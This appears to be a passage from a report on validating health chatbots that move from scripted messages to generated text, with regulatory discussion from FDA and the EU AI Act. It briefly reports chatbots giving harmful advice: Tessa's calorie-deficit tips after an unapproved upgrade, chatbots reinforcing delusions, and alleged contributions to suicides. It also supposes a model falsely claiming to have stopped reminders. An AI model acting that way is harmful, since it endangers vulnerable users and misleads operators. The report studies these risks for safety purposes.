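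The harm done by wrongly blocking a reply depends on what the user gets instead. If the pharmacy's bot sends message 6, which refers the user to the pharmacist, the user is no worse off than with the old scripted bot. An error message or an invitation to try again is a poor substitute, especially for someone who has just written about suicide. Woebot's program dealt with this by running its own crisis check first, so when it recognized a crisis, it showed the user helplines and the message never reached Microsoft's filter.

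Hepburn's article describes a much cruder filter. She tried a character on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, and found that certain words stopped the conversation until the user avoided them. Someone who mentioned suicide outright would have had to talk around it. The chatbot advised her to phrase her thoughts differently, though a chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence. The filter also failed to react to an indirect sentence that had triggered Therabot's emergency module, about feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". The service may have changed since.

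False alarms can also take up staff time. When Therabot's classifier detects a crisis, the program displays an emergency button and a team member calls or texts the user. Jacobson says the classifier sometimes reacts to people who are discussing death without intending to act. Therabot continues the conversation whether or not the alarm is false, because he would rather people kept using something they are already willing to use. ED ESSI sent only one risk alert in its trial, and the participant said it was an accident. A team can easily follow up one false alarm among 30 users, but at the same rate a service with 30,000 users would have 1,000.

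### Approving the replies in advance

An operator can avoid relying on a filter by using the generative model only before launch, to save some of the writing. The pharmacy might have a model draft 300 answers to questions that users have asked, including separate answers for each medicine. A pharmacist then reviews the drafts, correcting or rejecting them as needed, and the program stores the approved answers. No model writes anything during a conversation, so the output set is a table again, with perhaps 260 messages instead of ten. Reading all of them proves the content property, as before.

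Reviewers still have to read carefully, because a single reviewer can miss many errors, as the pharmacists in Jones and colleagues' study did. An error in a stored message also reaches everyone who gets that message until somebody corrects it.

*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough approval process for human-written answers. The chatbot answers questions about the American civil rights movement using the papers of John Henry McCray, a South Carolina newspaper publisher. For questions without a single correct answer, three history students each wrote a response, a historian combined them, and another expert scored the result for accuracy, completeness and readability. In the paper's example, the expert gave the lowest mark, a 1 for completeness, to an answer they found far too short to be useful. Most operators could not afford to have five people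 work on each answer for hundreds of messages.

A larger table also makes selection harder. A wrong choice among ten messages is often just unhelpful, but a bot choosing among 260 can send a correct answer about the wrong medicine, and the user may have no way to notice.

### Letting a model choose among approved messages

JEM uses Google's Dialogflow to match what the user types to one of a fixed set of intents, each of which starts a prewritten conversation. In the generative Lilobot, a language model does the matching. The program searches more than 2,000 labelled examples for those closest to the trainee's message, shows them to the model and asks it for the best intent or the word "unknown". Both components return only a label, so the design guarantees the content properties of the stored messages, but only statistical evidence supports the choice of message.

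JEM's design makes less depend on that choice. Pressing the "Get Urgent Help Now" button brings up the crisis services without any interpretation of text, so this selection property also holds by construction. When JEM can't match a message to anything, it sends a fixed reply that begins "I'm just a simple bot" and includes contact details for crisis services. A user therefore still gets those details if the classifier fails to recognize a suicidal statement at all.

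The pharmacy could copy this with little work by adding the crisis line to message 9. This would solve only part of the problem, because a suicidal remark that begins with "yes" would still get a thank-you instead of message 9.

### Calling the model at fixed points

Sharma and colleagues let the model write text only at certain points in their robotics-camp program. The scripted questions formed a state machine, a set of steps with rules for moving between them. When the model judged a child's answer inadequate, it wrote one follow-up question and judged the next answer. After three follow-ups, the program moved on regardless.

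In the nine sessions, the model wrote about 24 of the program's 213 messages. Two children never received a generated question, one because their answers were good and the other because the model accepted vague and unrelated answers. Some of the generated questions were repetitive.

This design guarantees the order of the scripted questions and a maximum of three generated messages after each, but not the content of those messages. The limit still helps an operator because it keeps the model from taking over the conversation and makes the number of replies to check predictable.

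A state machine can also fix a fault that generated text causes in the scripted steps. In the reminder bot, a user's "yes" to a generated question could lead the program to record the morning medicine as taken. The pharmacy can prevent this with a rule that the bot records medicine as taken only if the last message it sent was message 1 or 2. After any generated message, the bot has to ask the scripted question again. A reviewer can confirm from the rules that this prevents the error, whatever the model has written. However, it adds some repetition, which the generative model was partly meant to reduce.

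### Sending risky questions to scripted answers

In the hybrid version of Lighthouse, a small language model drafts an answer to every question. The program then estimates how risky the question is, using a weighted list of terms from civil rights history, and how reliable the draft is. If the risk score is low and confidence in the draft is high, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the program uses a rule-based component with answers that experts have approved.

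Aydin and colleagues compared this hybrid with the rule-based component alone and with several language models. On 50 factual questions, the rule-based version came first and the hybrid second. Both also did well on ten questions that called for judgement. However, the developers had trained the rule-based version on the questions in the test, so it already had the approved answers. Its success shows only that stored answers work for questions the developers foresaw.

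The scoring is also weak because it measured how closely each reply resembled the reference answer, so a language model that wrote several correct sentences lost points when the reference was a few words long. The test did not measure how often the program misjudged a question's risk, which is what an operator would most want to know. At one point the paper describes the hybrid as combining stored answers with paraphrasing by the model. If the model does reword approved answers, users may get text that no expert has read.

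For the pharmacy, the simplest version of this design would use a list of words such as "pill", "dose", "missed" and "mg". Any question containing one of these words would trigger message 6, and the model would answer the rest. This rule is a selection property that holds by construction as long as nothing else in the program can override it. If a high confidence score could outweigh the risk score, the rule would no longer be guaranteed, and the program could let through confident wrong answers, which the pharmacy needs to stop.

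The table shows how far each design supports the pharmacy's two requirements and similar properties.

| Design | What holds by construction | What has only statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Replies approved in advance | Content properties of every message; the crisis message once the bot has the right label | Whether the bot recognizes a crisis and picks a fitting reply |
| Model chooses among approved messages | Content properties of every message; the crisis message after a button press or a listed phrase, if the program checks these first | The crisis message after any other wording; whether the reply fits |
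| State machine that calls the model at fixed points | Content of the scripted messages, their order and the maximum number of generated ones | Content of the generated messages; the decision to move on |
| Risk score | An approved reply to every question with a listed term, if nothing can override the list | Content of all other answers; recognition of risk in other words |
| Filter on generated replies | Absence of listed words | Absence of any harm that a word list can't define |

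An operator can combine these designs, but the combined benefit is hard to predict. Suppose the pharmacy's list of risky words diverts 90 percent of the questions that would have produced a harmful answer, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, using both reduces the rate of harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 200,000. But both checks look for much the same words, so one exchange can get past both. A user who asks "What about the ones from yesterday?" uses no listed term, so the question goes to the model. If the model answers "Take those now as well", the filter finds no number or banned word, and the bot tells the user to take an unknown quantity of medicine.

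## Deciding when a change requires new validation

Even a well-designed chatbot needs retesting when something in it changes. If the pharmacy switches to a new model, adds a word to its filter or edits message 5, some earlier test results may no longer hold. But the pharmacy can't repeat every test after every edit. Safety engineers use a procedure called change impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat.

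### Recording what each property rests on

Before anyone changes the system, engineers list its safety properties and record what each one depends on, such as a part of the design, a test result or an assumption about the users. When somebody proposes a change, they identify every dependency it affects and repeat the proof or tests for the properties that rely on it. They keep the existing evidence for the other properties.

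In the scripted reminder bot, the proof that no message states a dose depends on the reviewed message table. If the pharmacy rewrites message 5, a reviewer can restore the proof by reading the new version, and the evidence for the crisis property still holds. If the pharmacy instead replaces the word lists with a classifier, it has to test again whether the bot recognizes suicidal statements, but nobody has to reread the messages.

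The procedure saves work only if each property depends on a few separate parts of the system. When a model writes replies, the operator has to sample again for every property whose evidence comes from sampled replies, even if the only change is a new model snapshot or one new sentence in the model's instructions.

### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened when engineers removed hardware safeguards without noticing how much depended on them. The Therac-25 was a cancer radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in dangerous configurations, whatever its software did. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, including routines from earlier machines. Between June 1985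 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software did not register part of the correction, and the machine fired a beam that was far too powerful. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses and tripped breakers because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

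The older machine's safe record was therefore evidence about the software and the circuits together. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. If the engineers had written "protective circuits" next to "no overdose", they would have seen that the new design relied on the software to prevent overdoses.

Like those circuits, the reminder bot's message table limits the harm an error can cause. The bot may have misread users for years without much harm, because the worst it could do was send the wrong one of ten approved messages. If a generative model starts answering some of the users, the same misreadings can have worse results.

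### Adding an answer feature to the reminder bot

Suppose the pharmacy wants a generative model to answer every message the bot labels QUESTION, instead of having the bot send message 6. The table shows the analysis for five properties.

| Property | What it rested on | What the feature touches | What the pharmacy has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message states a dose | All replies come from a table that someone has read | Some replies no longer come from the table | Test the generated answers |
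| A suicidal statement always brings message 8 | Recognition of the statement; the rule for DANGER; the wording of message 8 | None of these, but an unrecognized statement may now go to the model | Test suicidal remarks phrased as questions |
| STOP ends the reminders | A rule that sends message 10 and cancels the timer | Not the rule, but the model may claim to have stopped them | Test requests such as "can you stop these?" |
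| The bot records medicine as taken only when the user reports it | A "yes" can only answer a scripted question | The model can ask questions too | Accept a "yes" only directly after message 1 or 2 |
| Reminders arrive at the right hour | The timer and the user's settings | Nothing | Keep the old results |

Only the first property loses its proof outright, but the feature also affects the second. If a user writes "Would anyone notice if I took them all?" and the word list misses it, the bot labels the message QUESTION and now passes it to the model instead of sending message 6. A hasty analyst would overlook this because the feature changes neither the word list nor the rule for DANGER. The analyst therefore has to check whether the change alters the parts a property depends on, and what now happens when one of them fails.

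### Properties that nobody wrote down

The analysis covers only the properties on the list. The scripted bot also never tells anyone to stop taking a medicine, never suggests what illness a user might have and never promises to inform a doctor. Its ten messages ruled out these behaviors, so nobody had a reason to list them. Something similar may have happened with Tessa, since a rule against calorie targets would have looked pointless for a course that contained none.

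A reviewer can find such properties by asking what the new component can do that the old one couldn't. The reviewer can list what a message might do, such as instruct, promise, diagnose or recommend, and check which of these the ten messages do. For example, messages 7 and 8 tell users to ring a number, but no message tells them how to take their medicine.

Outside checklists also help. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces ten areas that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested for testing generative devices. They include staying within scope under pressure from the user, admitting uncertainty and adjusting doses for weight and kidney function. No checklist can cover everything a generative model might write.

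A safer approach is to record the old design's strongest property, which is that the bot sends only these ten messages. All the unwritten properties follow from it, and every feature that writes text violates it. Recording it therefore forces a review even if nobody can yet say what might go wrong, although reviewers must still work out what to test. NEDA's vice president was describing this property when she said that Tessa "can't go off script". There is no known record of anyone checking the 2022 upgrade against it.

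### How medical-software rules treat changes

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical-device software published in 2006 and amended in 2015, includes a form of change impact analysis. Its category "software of unknown provenance" covers components that were not developed for the device or that lack adequate development records. A rented language model fits this description. The manufacturer must identify the component's version, specify what the device needs from it, and check published lists of its known faults. When the component changes, the manufacturer must analyse whether the change could cause a hazard or interfere with an existing safeguard.

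These duties are hard to apply to a language model, because an alias can hide which version is running and no developer can publish a full list of the questions its model answers dangerously.

In the United States, many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. When the manufacturer later changes the software, it decides for itself whether to make a new submission. FDA explains the test in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017). A change that only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the device to its cleared specification normally doesn't need one. The manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission if the change creates a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't control, requires a new safeguard against such a risk,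 or could significantly affect how the device works clinically. If none of these conditions applies, the manufacturer keeps a written record of its reasoning.

If the reminder bot were a cleared device, the answer feature would need a new submission, since a double dose of some medicines can cause serious harm. But a bot that only sends reminders may not be a regulated device. The pharmacy would then have no cleared version for comparison and would have to ask whether the feature turns the bot into a device. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives recommending a dose as an example of an output with potentially more serious consequences. A disclaimer may not change this. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA noted that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction may not stop it from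 being one.

Other rules would apply if a drug company offered the bot. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) reports that FDA treats everything such software shows to patients as labelling for the drug. If the software is essential for using the drug safely, or good trials show that it clearly improves patients' health, the company should get FDA's approval before making certain changes to this text. Proving that an app works can therefore make its content slower to update. A company could submit a revised message table for approval, but it is hard to see how it could submit answers that a model generates only when a patient asks.

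### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer can also ask FDA to authorize some future changes at the same time as the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their possible effects and how the manufacturer will test them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer must assess the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

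Such a plan could help with forced model replacements. The pharmacy might propose to adopt any successor model that answers 3,000 set questions without stating a dose. The pharmacy could describe the test exactly but not the change, because the successor doesn't exist yet. Hall Render points to this tension between the plans and generative systems, and FDA has not settled it. A plan for replacing models would not cover the original switch from a message table to generated text, which changes what the product does.

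### The November 2025 committee meeting

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative mental-health devices on 6 November 2025. It considered a hypothetical prescription app in which a language model acts as a therapist for adults with depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none used generative AI for a mental-health condition.

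The members wanted strong surveillance after launch because the models are continually updated. They asked for checks for performance drift, clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm, and measures to prevent use of the device beyond its intended purpose. Several also thought it could be useful for the label to include information about the underlying model, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). With such a label, NEDA might at least have known that Tessa had a generative model.

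One member, Dr. Goodman, asked how often a constantly changing system should be revalidated, but nobody named an interval. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to share the monitoring with manufacturers. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that FDA should examine drift before approving a device, because it too often approves first and looks for problems later.

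Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, proposed that developers run the continuous tests themselves while FDA audits how they do it. This is probably the only affordable arrangement if models change every few months. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the tests, and an auditor may not notice that one is missing.

The clinical researcher Patricia Arean came closest to a rule when she said that if a chatbot develops a new therapeutic strategy, researchers must test that strategy in a separate trial. By this standard, the pharmacy could replace one model with another without a trial if both wrote the same kinds of reply. Tessa's advice on calorie deficits would have needed a trial, because the tested course contained no such advice.

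### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative devices in general. The paper states that it is not guidance and does not change policy.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA distinguishes changes the manufacturer makes from those an outside model developer makes. The options under consideration range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. The manufacturer could use the tests from the original approval as a baseline and repeat them after changing the model, its instructions, its retrieval method or its guardrails. FDA would want these tests run on the finished product, because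 a model that performs well alone can still fail with a particular set of instructions.

These ideas would fill a gap in the current rules. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz explains that under FDA's quality regulation, a design change after release triggers new verification. A generative device can change or drift without any discrete change by the manufacturer, so nothing would trigger the tests.

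FDA also asks how manufacturers can detect an outside developer's updates, and whether developers would voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. The agency mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics).

The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that FDA received hundreds of comments. The director of FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that this could take months or years. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

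### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if it happens after the system reaches the market, the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count, much as under an American change plan. If another company makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's legal duties, so a platform that added a generative feature to someone else's high-risk chatbot could become responsible for the result.

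However, many health chatbots are not high-risk. The high-risk category covers medical devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law, generally including software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It also covers certain listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients. A wellness coach or simple reminder service normally falls into neither group. If the pharmacy's bot began to advise individual patients on missed doses, it could become a device that needs outside assessment.

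The concept also fits a formerly scripted system poorly. The act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the scripted reminder bot may not legally be an AI system. Adding a model would then create a new AI system, which would be treated as one under the law regardless of which of the old bot's properties had been lost.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

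### What an operator can require by contract

These rules mostly address manufacturers, so an operator that rents a chatbot has to rely on its contract. After the shutdown, NEDA and Cass still disagreed about whether their contract had allowed the upgrade. Hall Render advises companies to review their contractual and technical controls over versions, audit rights, update notices, incident response and contingency planning. For a scripted chatbot, five contract terms matter most.

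The operator's contract with the platform should list which changes require notice: changes to the model, its hidden instructions, the documents it retrieves, the filters and the settings. If the contract requires notice only of "material" changes, the platform decides what is material, and it may not know which advice is dangerous for the operator's users. The platform can promise to forward its suppliers' retirement notices immediately, though it can't promise more notice than they give.

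**Consent to generated text.** Neither a general right to upgrade the software nor the operator's silence should count as consent. The clause works best if it says that the bot will send only the messages on an attached list. Any message can be checked against the list, which avoids arguments with the supplier about whether a rewording tool is "generative AI".

The platform should pin the model to a specific snapshot instead of using an alias, state which snapshot it uses, and treat replacing that snapshot as a change that needs notice and new tests.

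The operator needs access to full transcripts that record which component and model version wrote each message. Because the transcripts contain health information, the contract must also specify who may read them and how long they may be kept.

The operator should itself be able to switch off the generative feature and return to the script at any hour. The platform has to keep the scripted version working, and the operator and platform should both test the switch regularly. After switching back, the bot should repeat its last scripted question so it doesn't misread the user's next "yes".

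The platform should be free to make one kind of change without waiting for consent. If it discovers that the model is giving dangerous advice, it should be able to return to the script immediately and inform the operator afterwards.

A small charity may not be able to get such terms, particularly if, like NEDA, it pays nothing for the service. It could instead ask to pass each message, as the last step before sending, through its own short program that blocks anything not on the approved list. If the platform refuses that too, the charity cannot guarantee what its chatbot will send.

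### Chatbots outside the device rules

Even the strictest device rules would protect few users if most chatbots fell outside them. FDA's committee discussed products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". That description could cover a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, such as Tessa, but FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk functions, and there is no known FDA review of Tessa. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) notes that many mental-health products claim a clinical benefit without FDA authorization.

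Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that existing rules deal with the main risks. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Tessa's history supports her point, since people with eating disorders used it although it was meant for people at risk of developing one.

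Companies outside the device rules still face other laws. Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes new state restrictions on therapy chatbots and the January 2026 settlement of five lawsuits in which families alleged that chatbots had contributed to suicides and mental-health crises among minors. Lawsuits can make companies more careful, but they usually come after the harm, and they don't establish which tests an operator should repeat after an update.

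### The cost of testing again

If every new model required another six-month trial like Tessa's, few operators could afford to keep a generative chatbot running.

Developers can answer many safety questions with less expensive methods. FDA mentions shadow deployment, in which a system processes real cases without affecting anyone's care. The pharmacy could continue to send message 6 while the model drafts an answer that only reviewers see. If the bot sends 10,000 replies a month and one in 100 answers a question, the reviewers will have 300 drafts after three months. If none states a dose, the upper bound on the rate of drafts that do is 1 percent. No user will have seen a generated answer during the test.

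The pharmacy learns nothing about longer exchanges from this method, because users who receive message 6 don't write the follow-up questions that a generated answer would have prompted. Staff could act out some of these exchanges before the launch.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, argues strongly for this, saying that a study before launch measures one frozen version and can bankrupt a company, while monitoring continues for as long as the product does. The retirement of the models in the Woebot trial supports the point about frozen versions. But monitoring detects a harmful reply only after a user has received it, so the exchange makes more sense for a bot whose worst mistake is an irrelevant answer than for one that might tell a user to double a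 dose. Lenz adds that FDA has previously said later data could fill such gaps, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Keeping the generative model away from important decisions also reduces the retesting that a change requires. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language-model conversation around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. If the model in such a product changes, the manufacturer has to retest how it talks to patients and passes information to the protocol, but the protocol's rules stay the same.

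### Delay and the end of Woebot

Slow approval can also harm users by delaying improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update seems to have improved ChatGPT's replies to people at risk of suicide. An operator that took a year to approve a similar update would have given these users worse replies in the meantime. This is a good reason to test crisis replies first and quickly, but not to skip the other tests.

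Woebot is the best-known example of a product shut down partly because of regulation. Woebot Health closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. She said language models had made this worse because the technology was moving faster than the agency, which had not yet worked out how to regulate it.

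Users thus lost a chatbot whose messages people had written and clinicians had reviewed, while general-purpose chatbots remained available without such review. Researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong told FDA's committee that many people use general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support, and that these chatbots can reinforce delusions and give dangerous advice. Strict rules for specialised products may reduce overall safety if they drive users to general-purpose ones, but nobody has measured how many of Woebot's users switched.

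Darcy's explanation is a company's account of its own closure, and regulation was probably not the only obstacle. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the same committee that health insurers and other payers favoured prescription products with FDA clearance and did not yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. A company like Woebot Health therefore had to pay for the approval process before it could expect much income from approval.
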